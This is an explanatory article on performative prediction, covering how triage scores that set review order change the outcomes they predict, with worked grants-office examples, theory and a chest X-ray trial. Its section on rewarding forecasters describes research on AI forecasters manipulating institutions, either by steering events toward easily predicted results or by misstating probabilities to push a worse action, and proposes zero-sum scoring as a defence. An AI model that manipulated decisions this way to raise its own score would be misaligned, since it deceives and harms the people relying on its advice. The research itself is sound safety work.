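# How predictive scores that decide what gets reviewed first change the outcomes they predict

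## How a score that sets the order of review can change the result

Predictive triage uses a statistical score to choose which cases staff review first or most closely when there are more cases than they can handle. Radiology departments use it to decide which scans to read first, schools to pick pupils for extra support, and visa offices to sort applications. AI developers can use it to choose which models to test before release.

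A grants office might receive 1,000 applications a month and have enough staff to review about half of them properly. A model trained on earlier applications scores each new one, and staff read them in order, starting with the highest score. This order can affect which applications succeed, though the managers would probably say it only decides when each one is read and merit decides the rest. An application near the bottom reaches a tired reader in the last week of the month, perhaps too late for anyone to call about a missing document. If it fails, the low score looks correct, and the failure goes into the data used to train the next model.

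*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry that forecasts change outcomes to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasting was impossible because any authoritative forecast would cause activity that altered the outcome. Since 2020, machine-learning researchers have used the term "performative prediction" for a prediction whose use changes the distribution of the data it is about. They use "outcome performativity" for the special case in which the prediction changes a case's outcome but not its recorded features. The grants office mostly fits this special case, since the contents of an application are on file before anyone scores it.

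### Scores, cut-offs and two measures of quality

A score is a number that a model trained on past cases assigns to a new one. It is usually the estimated probability of a favourable outcome, one that the scored party or the institution hopes for, such as passing a test, surviving, graduating or winning approval. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which uses more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 6 to 9 to estimate the probability that the pupil will graduate on time.

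A ranking keeps only the order of the scores, while a cut-off divides the cases into groups that staff may treat differently. The Wisconsin system, for example, sorts pupils into low, moderate and high risk. Two pupils with scores of 0.79 and 0.81 have nearly the same predictions, but a cut-off at 0.80 can put one in a support programme and leave the other out.

Calibration is the usual test of whether a score can be read as a probability. A score is calibrated if about 70% of the cases scored 0.7 have a good outcome, and likewise for every other value. The AUC ("area under the curve") measures only how well the score sorts cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with a good outcome ranks above a randomly chosen case with a bad one, with ties counting as half. Random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. *The Impact of Medication Non-adherence on Adverse Outcomes* (2025)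 tested a county's risk scores on patients with schizophrenia and called AUCs of 0.74 and 0.75 moderate and one of 0.88 strong.

A score can do well on calibration and badly on AUC, or the reverse. If half of all applications succeed, a model that gives every application 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting them. Halving every score from a good model would ruin its calibration without changing its AUC.

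Both measures depend on recorded outcomes, and in a sorted queue the staff have already acted on the scores by the time the outcomes arrive. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a risk score estimates the likelihood of a bad outcome if nobody intervenes. People often take a high score as a recommendation to intervene, but the score doesn't estimate what would happen after the intervention. A list sorted by risk puts a high-risk patient who is beyond help ahead of a moderate-risk patient who is easy to save, which is the wrong order if the aim is to do the most good.

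### Separating the place from the case

Comparing cases at the front of a queue with those at the back is a poor way to measure how the queue's order affects outcomes. For example, *Intensive care unit admission from the emergency department* found higher mortality among patients who reached intensive care within four hours than among those who waited longer. This is probably because doctors move the sickest patients fastest, and the difference did not persist after the researchers adjusted for the confounding factors they had measured.

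The quantity of interest is the causal effect of position, which is how much a case's outcome would change if its place in the ranking changed but the case itself stayed the same. *Performative Power* (2022) defines this effect for a website with two display slots as the change in the share of viewers who choose the item that started on top when the two items are swapped. For the grants office, it is the difference between the decision an application would get if it were read 40th and the decision the same application would get if it were read 900th.

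An organisation can't measure how review order affects a single application, but it can shuffle the order for a random share of cases and compare average outcomes. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes such a test on the search results of an online marketplace for hiring professionals. Higher positions had a considerable advantage, which fell steeply over the first few places, but the effect was much smaller than the company had estimated from its ordinary, unshuffled data. Where no one has shuffled the order, position may therefore still matter, but estimates of its effect may be too high.

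### Five routes from the ranking to the result

The simplest way a score can change an outcome is by delaying care. In *Rapid transfer to specialist orthopaedic ward reduces mortality in hip fracture patients*, a study of 6,170 older patients, those who took more than four hours to get from the emergency department to the ward had 30-day mortality 44% higher than the rest, after adjustment for age, other illnesses, mobility and the wait for surgery. A larger study, *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department* (2022), used admissions from every major emergency department in England over two years. According to Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*, its main finding was one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours. Both studies are observational, and the hip patients who moved late were already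 frailer, which may explain some of the difference in mortality. Scores did not cause these delays, but a score that sends a patient to the back of the queue could affect the outcome through the same kind of delay.

A case's place in the order may also affect how thoroughly the reviewer examines it. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) examines this effect in marking at one public university. Canvas, the university's teaching software, lists submissions alphabetically by surname unless the marker chooses otherwise. Work marked 50th to 60th scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten pieces and drew harsher comments. Students whose work was marked later also asked for regrading more often, which suggests that the marking got worse, not that markers became better at spotting mistakes. The pattern held when markers worked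 in a roughly random order. When they worked from Z to A, students with surnames early in the alphabet got the lower marks.

How much a student called Zhu loses from this is less clear. The text of the preprint gives the loss for surnames from U to Z as 0.15 standard deviations, but the axis of its chart stops at 0.02. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported the gap between the two ends of the alphabet as 0.6 points out of 100.

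Not every queue behaves this way. *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) looked for an order effect when students graded between 8 and 12 of each other's projects, and could not distinguish the real pattern of top marks from a shuffled one. Twelve projects may be too few to cause fatigue. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 people scored the same five items, with two people assigned to each of the 120 possible orders. The two weakest items scored lower the later they came, while the strongest scored somewhat higher. The proposed explanation is that people score cautiously at first, in case something more extreme is coming. If so, an early place would raise the scores of weak work and lower those of strong work, and adding a fixed number of points for position would not correct both.

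Institutions usually intend a score to change the result by directing help. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) notes that school counsellors often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed threshold. If the attention works, a pupil just below the threshold may graduate while a nearly identical pupil just above it may not.

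A score can also change the result by shaping what the reviewer expects. A homebuyer who has read an online valuation views the house with a price already in mind, and *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites evidence that Zillow's estimates affect sale prices. Similarly, a reviewer may treat an inconsistency as a mistake in a file scored 0.9 but as a lie in one scored 0.2. An office can reduce this effect by hiding the score, although staff who know that the files are sorted can still guess a good deal from how far down the pile they are.

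Finally, people may change their behavior to influence their scores. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a family who buy books after learning that a model of student success counts the books in the home. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) includes the example of a patient who might exaggerate symptoms at discharge because patients rated high-risk get more follow-up care. This route changes the recorded features of a case, so it falls outside outcome performativity. It may also change the outcome, as when a loan applicant pays off debts to improve their score and becomes a safer borrower, but hiding the debts would not make the applicant any safer.

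### When only the record changes

A ranking can also change what people record without changing the result itself. Suppose two restaurant kitchens have ten hygiene faults each. The score marks one as likely to fail, so an inspector spends two hours there and finds eight faults. A 20-minute visit to the other finds four. The detection rate, the share of real problems that a given depth of review finds, was 80% in the first kitchen and 40% in the second, so the first appears twice as bad in the records. In other cases, outcomes are missing from the record. A bank that lends only to applicants with good scores never learns whether the others would have repaid (researchers call such data selective labels).

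Whether the order of review changes the result or only the record depends on what counts as the result. A patient's death or a dirty kitchen is a fact regardless of what is in the file, while a mark or a visa decision is itself a reviewer's verdict. An essay is no worse for being 55th in the pile, but the student still gets the lower mark and faces its consequences.

### Which way the effect runs

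A self-fulfilling prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely, and a self-defeating one makes it less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an everyday example of each. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a film displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts a road will be empty sends drivers onto it until it fills up.

In a review queue the direction depends on who gets the extra attention and on whether that attention is help or suspicion. Being at the top of the list is good news for a film and bad news for a tax return. With the score read as the chance of a favourable outcome, there are four combinations:

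| Who gets extra attention | The attention is help | The attention is suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with high scores | Self-fulfilling: staff chase missing papers for promising applications | Self-defeating: auditors dig hardest into the files they expect to pass |
| Cases with low scores | Self-defeating: tutoring keeps a struggling pupil in school | Self-fulfilling: extra checks turn up faults in applications rated risky |

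A predictive score can change an outcome by prompting people to withdraw help as well as to give it. Fybish and Susnjak contrast two hospital models. A forecast that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. When a model forecasts that a patient will probably be readmitted soon, the hospital can respond with a follow-up that keeps the patient at home. A model retrained on those successes will underestimate the risk of readmission for later patients who get no follow-up.

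### A score made of noise

When a score is self-fulfilling, it can look informative even if it is worthless. Suppose the grants office's model ranks applications by the applicant's surname initial, which has no bearing on merit, and every application would have a 50% chance of approval if review order made no difference. If the top half gain 10 percentage points from fresh readers and helpful phone calls, and the bottom half lose 10, their chances of approval become 60% and 40%.

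| | Approved | Refused | Recorded approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| Bottom 500 | 200 | 300 | 40% |

The office now retrains its model on these results. The new model gives a score of 0.6 to applications from the favoured end of the alphabet and 0.4 to the others. These scores are calibrated because they match the rates at which the office approves each group.

The AUC compares every approved application with every refused one, which makes 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs. The approved application has the higher score in 90,000 pairs (300 × 300) and the lower score in 40,000 (200 × 200). The remaining 120,000 pairs are ties, and each counts as half. The AUC is therefore (90,000 + 60,000) / 250,000 = 0.60, even though the score began with no information.

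When the office sorts next month's pile with the new model, the order and the rates stay the same, and further retraining changes nothing. The model is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Perdomo writes that an observer who saw only data of this kind might conclude that the model had no influence on events and was "just a great predictor". The observer also could not tell from the recorded rates whether the top half had received real help or only a more lenient reading.

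With a 50% starting rate and equal halves, raising the rate by *d* in one half and lowering it by *d* in the other produces an AUC of 0.5 + *d*. To reach the 0.75 that counted as moderate for the county's hospitalisation score, place in the order alone would have to shift the rate by 25 percentage points in each direction. Reader fatigue and missed phone calls probably wouldn't have that large an effect. The new model also needs access to whatever set the old order. If the office had drawn lots each month and kept no record of them, the model could not have learned the effect of place in the order.

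If the office put a random tenth of applications in random places in the queue, it would approve 50% of those from each end of the alphabet, and the AUC of the surname score in that tenth would drop to 0.50. Approval rates for the same applications would still split 60 to 40 by place in the queue, and that gap measures the effect of queue position.

If the office instead gives its extra care to the low scorers, they gain the 10 points and the high scorers lose them. The favoured surnames then have a 40% approval rate and the others 60%. A model retrained on that month's results reverses the order, so the extra care moves to the other end of the alphabet and the rates swap again. Fybish and Susnjak call this repeated reversal model oscillation and list it among the risks of retraining. Each new model in the grants office would have an AUC of 0.40 on the applications it had just sorted, below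 the 0.50 expected from random ordering.

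## The theory of predictions that alter what they predict

Morgenstern's objection to economic forecasting received a partial answer in 1954. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who worked on prices, and Herbert Simon, who worked on election forecasts, asked whether a published forecast can still come true after people react to it. They showed that at least one such forecast exists whenever a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome. Simon's argument can be drawn in a square, with forecasts from 0 to 1 along the bottom and outcomes from 0 to 1 up the side. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, along which the forecast equals the outcome.

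Suppose the grants office publishes a monthly forecast, θ, of the share of applications that will succeed. Reviewers see the forecast, and a higher one makes them more generous. Before the office published forecasts, 30% of applications succeeded. Now the share that succeeds is 0.30 + 0.25θ.

The office first forecasts a success rate of 0.30, and 37.5% succeed. It then retrains, which here means announcing the last observed rate as its next forecast. The forecasts run 0.30, 0.375, 0.394, 0.398 and settle at 0.40. That forecast is accurate because announcing it produces a success rate of 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.40.

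### From one forecast to a model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "performative prediction" and extended this idea to models that make a separate prediction for each case. In their framework, θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the mix of cases and outcomes that arises when an institution uses the model θ. For the grants office, D(θ) is a set of applications in which a share of 0.30 + 0.25θ succeeds.

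A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts a case z. One common choice is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

In this formula, the parameters appear in both the prediction and the data. In ordinary machine learning they appear only in the prediction, because the institution's choice of model doesn't change the data.

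A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model, such as the one based on surnames, only has to beat other models on the data that its own use produced. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that stability is much easier to check. An institution can collect data under its current model, retrain, and see whether the model changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, the institution would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that model's own use would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. A grants office that announces 0.40 sees 40% succeed every month, so it has no reason in its records to try another number.

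The framework leaves out two things that matter for triage. Its map from models to data has no memory, so the same model always produces the same data, whereas a queue carries this month's backlog into the next. The framework also doesn't include the option of using no model, so the effect of introducing one is undefined, as *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out. For example, the framework can compare a forecast of 0.40 with one of 0.35, but it can't compare either with the 30% success rate before the office published forecasts.

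### When retraining settles down

Retraining is the usual response when a model's data drift away from what it learned. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if εβ/γ is less than 1. The three symbols measure different things:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. It limits how far the distribution of cases and outcomes can move for each unit of change in θ. The distance between two distributions here is the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one heap of probability into the other.
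- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how fast the slope of the loss, taken with respect to θ, changes when the data or the parameters change.
- γ is the curvature of the loss. It sets a minimum on how sharply the loss rises as θ moves away from its best value.

Each new model differs more from the last when the data are more sensitive to predictions, and less when the loss is more sharply curved. After *k* rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)^*k* times the distance at the start. For the grants office, ε is 0.25 because changing the forecast by 1 changes the success rate by 0.25. Squared error has β = 2 and γ = 2, so εβ/γ is also 0.25. The gap between the forecast and the stable value of 0.40 therefore shrinks to a quarter of its size each month, from 0.10 to 0.025 and then to about 0.006.

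If a condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one counterexample, every case fails when the forecast chance of success is 0.5 or higher, and every case succeeds when it is lower. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable forecast exists. In another, the loss has no curvature, and retraining can jump between two extremes however weakly the data respond to the model. The second result surprised people used to ordinary machine learning, where curvature mostly affects how quickly training reaches the best model, not whether it gets there.

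At a triage cut-off, the treatment of a case changes abruptly. If many cases have nearly the same score, a slight change in the model can move them all across the cut-off at once, and the sensitivity becomes very large. When scores are spread out, few cases cross at a time, so the condition may still hold. The theorem also assumes that the institution sees outcomes for cases of every kind, which isn't true of an inspectorate that learns only from the places it checked.

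### The most accurate forecast and the most helpful one

The office's stable forecast is 0.40, but its most accurate forecast is 0.35. The squared error of a forecast θ is (1 − θ)² for each application that succeeds and θ² for each that fails. Averaged over the outcomes that the forecast leads to, the error is 0.30 − 0.35θ + 0.5θ², which is lowest at θ = 0.35.

| Announced forecast | Share that succeeds | Average squared error |
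|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.3750 | 0.24000 |
| 0.35 | 0.3875 | 0.23875 |
| 0.40 | 0.4000 | 0.24000 |
| 1.00 | 0.5500 | 0.45000 |

When the office announces a forecast of 0.35, 38.75% of applications succeed, so the forecast is not calibrated. It still has the lowest error because outcomes are easier to predict the further their rate is from 50%, and announcing a lower forecast reduces the success rate. For every 10,000 applications, moving from 0.40 to 0.35 reduces the error by about half of one percent, and 125 fewer applicants receive grants. An office that wanted as many successes as possible would announce 1.00 and accept nearly twice the error.

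Minimising error therefore conflicts with improving outcomes here. The conflict arises because the office measures the forecast's error on each application separately. If it compared the forecast only with the month's overall rate, a forecast of 0.40 would have no error, which is why the economists of 1954 didn't encounter this conflict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into learning, which means fitting the data that the current model produces, and steering, which means moving the data to where prediction is easier. Suppose the office now announces a forecast of 0.40 and considers lowering it to 0.35. On the current applications, 40% of which succeed, the lower forecast would raise the error from 0.2400 to 0.2425, a loss in learning. But the lower announcement would also change the applications' success rate. This steering effect would take 0.00375 off the error, bringing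 it to 0.23875, which is below the original 0.2400.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the most accurate model widens the difference between two kinds of case. Without the model's influence, one kind succeeds with probability ½ + μ and the other with probability ½ − μ. Forecasts of ½ + θ and ½ − θ shift those probabilities by a further εθ in the same directions. At the stable value, θ = μ/(1 − ε), the forecasts match the outcomes they produce. The most accurate model uses the optimal value, μ/(1 − 2ε), which is larger. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the stable forecasts are about 72% and 28%. The optimal forecasts of 75% and 25% overstate the difference between the two kinds and also widen it, to actual rates of 72.5% and 27.5%.

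These gaps are small because the effects are mild. If the loss changes by at most L_z for each unit of change in the data, a stable model and an optimal one are at most 2L_zε/γ apart. For the grants office, this bound is 0.25 and the actual gap is 0.05.

When a forecast strongly affects the outcome, retraining can settle on the least accurate forecast possible. Suppose the success rate were 0.10 + 0.80θ, which would require an implausibly powerful announcement. The ratio εβ/γ is 0.8, so retraining still converges. It settles at 0.50, where the squared error is 0.25, the highest for any forecast between 0 and 1. If the office announced 0, 10% would succeed, and if it announced 1, 90% would succeed; in both cases the squared error would be only 0.10.

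### One predictor for several aims

An office may not know in advance which aim it will pursue. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, note that the 2020 framework fixes a single loss function before training, so an office that changes its aim has to start again. They also note that an optimal model is very hard to find if the data can respond to predictions in any way. They therefore narrow the problem to outcome performativity, in which the recorded features of a case stay fixed.

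In their set-up, a case *x* comes from a fixed distribution, someone makes a decision or prediction ŷ about it, and the outcome is favourable with probability p*(*x*, ŷ), which they call "Nature". Anyone who knew p* could find the best decision for each case under any loss function by comparing the options. But nobody knows p*, and it may be too complicated to learn.

Kim and Perdomo show that a much simpler function can often replace it. Their "performative omnipredictor" estimates the chance of a favourable outcome for each case under each possible decision, and the user picks the decision with the lowest expected loss. The resulting decisions are nearly as good as those of the best rule in a chosen set, for every loss function in a chosen collection. The predictor's size depends on how complicated those losses and rules are, not on how complicated Nature is.

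Suppose such a predictor gives application A an 80% chance of success if a reviewer reads it early and 75% if late, and application B 50% if early and 30% if late. Only one can go first. Reading A first yields 1.10 expected successes and reading B first yields 1.25, so an office that wants the most successes should start with B. Ranking by an ordinary score would put A first. An office that wanted the most accurate forecasts would also start with A, because the expected total squared error is 0.37 with A first and about 0.44 with B first.

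Kim and Perdomo's learning method needs past cases with randomly assigned decisions, so that the effect of reading an application early can be separated from differences between the applications that usually get read early and the rest. Given such data, ordinary supervised learning is enough. Their rule also decides each case on its own, but an office with a fixed number of early places has to weigh cases against each other, as in the choice between A and B.

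### How much an institution can move people

Steering pays only if the institution has real influence. *Performative Power* measures that influence as the largest average change that any action open to a firm would cause in the people who use its service:

P = the largest value, over actions *f*, of the average expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) describes participant *u* as things stand, and z_f(u) describes the same participant if the firm takes action *f*. The paper proves that when P is small, a firm that fits a model to its existing data does almost as well as one that accounts for its own influence. It also shows that competition lowers P, which falls to zero in a simple model with two firms offering perfect substitutes. Public authorities usually face no such competition, because applicants have no second authority to try.

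Nobody can test every possible action, but the effect of any one action puts a floor under P. The paper uses this to connect power with the causal effect of position, which it defines by swapping the two items that a website shows each viewer:

effect of position = | average over viewers of (Y₁ − Y₀) |

Y₁ records whether the viewer chooses the original top item after the swap, and Y₀ whether the viewer chooses it without the swap. By the theorem, P is at least as large as the swap's effect on this choice. The proof uses a small adjustment to the scores, just big enough to reverse the top two items for every viewer at once. This adjustment is one of the actions open to the firm, so P can't be smaller than the change the adjustment causes.

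The paper applies the theorem to an earlier study of search advertising, which estimated that moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing. The average in the second slot was about 0.0233, so the move raised clicks by about 21%.

The theorem requires an assumption called no interference to get from single swaps to a swap for everyone. A viewer who sees the same arrangement under two scoring systems must behave the same way under both, whatever other people see. This assumption is reasonable for advertisements because one person's search results rarely affect another person's clicks.

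A review queue is different, because the people affected are the cases themselves. Moving one application forward pushes at least one other back. Suppose applications read early have a 60% chance and those read late have a 40% chance, as in the surname example. Reversing the queue changes every application's chance by 20 points, but the total number of successes stays the same. A manager who found the 20-point effect in an experiment would be wrong to conclude that better ordering could raise the approval rate by 20 points.

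The assumption holds if an application's chance of approval depends only on its own place in line, even though moving one application up pushes others back. It fails if the chance also depends on which applications hold the other places. The third file in line may wait 40 minutes behind two simple files but most of a day behind two complicated ones. And if the office has money for only 500 grants, approving an application near the front can mean refusing one near the back, even when both are good.

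The institution still has performative power in these cases, but experiments that move single files no longer measure it properly. A better test would switch the whole office between scored and random order from week to week and compare all the outcomes under each. This would count the losses of the displaced files as well as the gains of the promoted ones. However, the test would need many more weeks than a file-by-file test needs files, and any backlog carried over between weeks would make the two orders harder to compare.

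### Detecting the effect before using a model

Most of this theory assumes that predictions affect outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a way to test that assumption before anyone trains or deploys a model. The method randomly assigns one of two predictions to each case, waits for the outcomes and compares the two groups with a standard statistical test. Random assignment keeps the groups similar, just as shuffling a review queue keeps the cases reviewed early similar to those reviewed late.

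They derive a formula for the number of cases needed in each group:

N = χ² × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

In this formula, α₀ and α₁ are the rates of favourable outcomes under the two predictions, and χ² is the test's threshold, 3.841 at the usual 5% level. If the rates were 60% and 40%, the grants office would need about 48 applications per group to detect the difference. At 52% and 48%, it would need about 1,200, and at 50.5% and 49.5%, more than 19,000. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available.

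Even these numbers are too low. The formula gives the group size at which the average test result just reaches the threshold, so a study of that size would miss a real effect about half the time. To detect it four times in five, the office would need roughly twice as many applications.

Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the method on six real datasets to which they had added artificial effects, and then on records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion retailer that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Placement had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was tiny, and the method detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other don't establish that the groups differ, and an effect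 this small would be easy to miss. The results are therefore too weak to support the paper's suggestion that placement may matter for men and not for women.

The test can also miss effects that cancel out. In the scoring experiment with 240 people, a late place lowered the scores of weak items and raised those of the strongest, so a comparison of overall averages might find little effect even though position mattered for nearly every item. The authors acknowledge this limit, and they also assume that outcomes arrive promptly and are recorded without error. Randomly assigning predictions may be unethical in medicine and other fields where they decide who gets care. The authors conclude that if an effect is too subtle to test for at an acceptable cost, it may be wrong to deploy a model in that setting unless some other method can detect the effect.

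### What a pilot can teach

If an institution first tests a score in a few offices, the results may not carry over to wider use, because the people whose cases are in the pilot react to the score and so will everyone else later. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove upper limits on the extra error a model can have outside its pilot, while assuming almost nothing about how people respond.

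In the worst case under these assumptions, predictions that hold in the pilot fail in the wider population. For example, a navigation app might be tested in San Francisco. If drivers there behave just as the app predicts, retraining on their trips makes it look better and better. If drivers in the rest of the Bay Area then do the opposite of what it predicts, the app fails, and nothing in the pilot data showed that it would.

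The limits also show a trade-off between changing people's outcomes and learning from them. The larger the share of pilot cases that respond to the model, the less the pilot guarantees about everyone else. A bigger pilot doesn't solve this if the same share responds, because more data reduce only sampling uncertainty.

Rodemann and colleagues used German employment records to study 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. For 1,816 of them, or 3%, at least one recorded detail changed within 14 days. The researchers treated those changes as if a model's predictions had caused them. Under that assumption, with 95% confidence, the model's error outside the sample would exceed its training error by no more than 0.30 on a logarithmic scale. Sampling accounted for 0.01 of this limit and the changed records for 0.29. The limit is loose, since always forecasting 50% gives an error of only 0.69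 on the same scale. The researchers present it as an illustration because employment agencies rarely keep records of past predictions. In a partly simulated version, the limit grew as the agency sent more people to job training.

They advise deploying the model fitted before the pilot and using the pilot to estimate how many people will react. Each round of retraining on changed data weakens the guarantee for the new model but also adds evidence about the size of the reaction.

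Knowing how the outcome responds to the prediction helps much more. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) considers predictions that change the chance of an outcome linearly. In one of its examples, a pessimistic diagnosis makes a patient's disease more likely to progress. If the original chance is *p* and the strength of the effect is *a*, the new chance is (1 − *a*)*p* + *a*. With *a* = 0.1, a 40% chance becomes 46%.

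When the size and form of the shift are known, researchers can correct the error estimate in advance, using only data from before the model was in use. Any family of models that can learn an ordinary yes-or-no task from enough examples can then learn this one too. When the shift could take any form, a proof shows that no amount of earlier data is enough. An experiment with randomly assigned predictions is one way to get the missing information.

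### Rewarding forecasters for accuracy

The grants office would be more accurate if it announced 0.35, but it would have to search for that number deliberately, and a forecaster paid for accuracy has a reason to do so. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) examines this incentive in the context of advice from powerful AI systems, though the argument also applies to human experts.

Economists and statisticians usually pay forecasters using a "strictly proper scoring rule", under which an honest probability earns the highest expected score. Two examples are squared error, where lower is better, and the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Honesty is guaranteed to earn the best expected score only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. Expected scores are also higher when the event is closer to certain, so a forecaster who can influence the event gains by making it more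 certain. In the case of the very powerful announcement, the honest forecast of 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25, while forecasts of 0% and 100% both have expected squared errors of 0.10. A forecaster paid for accuracy would do equally well whether nearly all the applicants succeeded or nearly all failed.

Training a model on a fixed set of old records doesn't reward it for making its predictions come true, because its predictions can't change those records. Hudson describes other ways the behaviour could arise. A system might search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Competition could also produce the behaviour without any intent. If a hospital tries several suppliers' models and keeps whichever was most accurate in use, it will tend to favour models that make their own predictions come true.

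One remedy is to predict the outcome under each possible decision, as Kim and Perdomo's predictor does. Once the decision is fixed, the forecast no longer affects the outcome, but the forecaster can still influence which decision the institution makes. Hudson repeats an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm in which action A has a 50% chance of a good outcome and action B has a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the institution chooses A and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the forecaster claims that A has only a 20% chance, the institution chooses B, the worse action, but B's outcome is easier to predict, so the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.56.

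Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can keep a single forecaster honest if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the institution always takes the action that looks best. Other researchers have shown that the institution can keep the forecaster honest about every action by choosing among them at random, but this means giving even bad actions some chance of being chosen. The institution can also pay the forecaster according to how good the outcome is, but then it has to put a value on every outcome in advance.

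Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and paying each one their own score minus the average score of the others. An outcome that is easier to predict raises everyone's score equally, so a forecaster gains nothing by steering towards it. If both forecasters tell the lie about action A, each gets zero. If one switches to the truth and the institution acts on the more favourable forecast, it chooses A. The honest forecaster then expects a score of −0.69 and the other −0.92, so honesty earns a net 0.22. Hudson proves that under this arrangement the institution always takes its preferred action in equilibrium, and that only zero-sum payments achieve this.

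The main proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters don't. In a toy environment, Hudson found that training models on the zero-sum score improved their accuracy and the decisions based on them, and could remove manipulation the models had already learned. Two models that a hospital or a grants office trained on the same biased records would probably make the same mistakes, and rewarding them based on the difference between their scores would do little to expose those mistakes.

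## Hospital scans: reading the suspicious ones first

Radiology comes close to isolating the causal effect of queue position. When software moves a chest X-ray up the reading list, only the time of the reading changes, while the patient, the image and the available readers stay the same. By contrast, a prediction that guides treatment can also change the care. Departments have traditionally read scans in order of arrival, except those a doctor has marked urgent. Triage software checks each incoming scan and flags suspicious ones so that someone reads them sooner. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 87 of these products by late 2025, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), in which FDA researchers model the products' side effects.

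A scan is flagged when its score passes a cut-off. A flag that works as intended is a self-defeating prediction, because the patient gets earlier treatment and does better than the flag implied.

### Switching the order on and off by day

The best evidence on whether this happens comes from LungIMPACT, a randomised trial that Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. It covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors requested at five English hospital trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. A program called qXR examined every X-ray, and the radiologist or radiographer trained to interpret X-rays who wrote the report could see its markings.

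The researchers randomly assigned each weekday at each site to have prioritisation on or off. qXR marked the films either way, but when prioritisation was on, qXR also alerted staff to every film it suspected was abnormal so that they could report it immediately. The comparison therefore measures the effect of order, not of AI help with the reading. Randomising by day also evened out differences in staffing and avoided asking individual patients for consent, which might have led staff to look at their scans more carefully than usual.

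| Median time from X-ray to | Prioritisation off | Prioritisation on | Ratio, on to off (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |
| Start of cancer treatment | 73 days | 76 days | 1.00 (0.84–1.19) |

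The ratios compare geometric means, a kind of average that a few very long waits don't dominate. Only the time to report changed significantly. Doctors diagnosed 269 lung cancers after X-rays on prioritised days and 289 after X-rays on other days, and the cancers were at similar stages in the two groups.

Computed tomography (CT) produces a much more detailed image than an X-ray and is the usual next step when an X-ray looks suspicious. The 53-day median is misleading because it includes CT scans that patients had later for unrelated reasons. Among CT scans done within 14 days of the X-ray, the median wait was 8 days in both groups.

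That restricted comparison leaves out how many patients had a CT scan within the 14 days, which was 1,452 of 42,833 (3.4%) with prioritisation and 1,314 of 44,112 (3.0%) without it. If every patient's result were independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand trials. But the trial randomised days, not patients, and this comparison was chosen afterwards from many possible ones. The gap is a hint that prioritisation led a few more patients to have an early scan, but there is no sign that they were diagnosed earlier.

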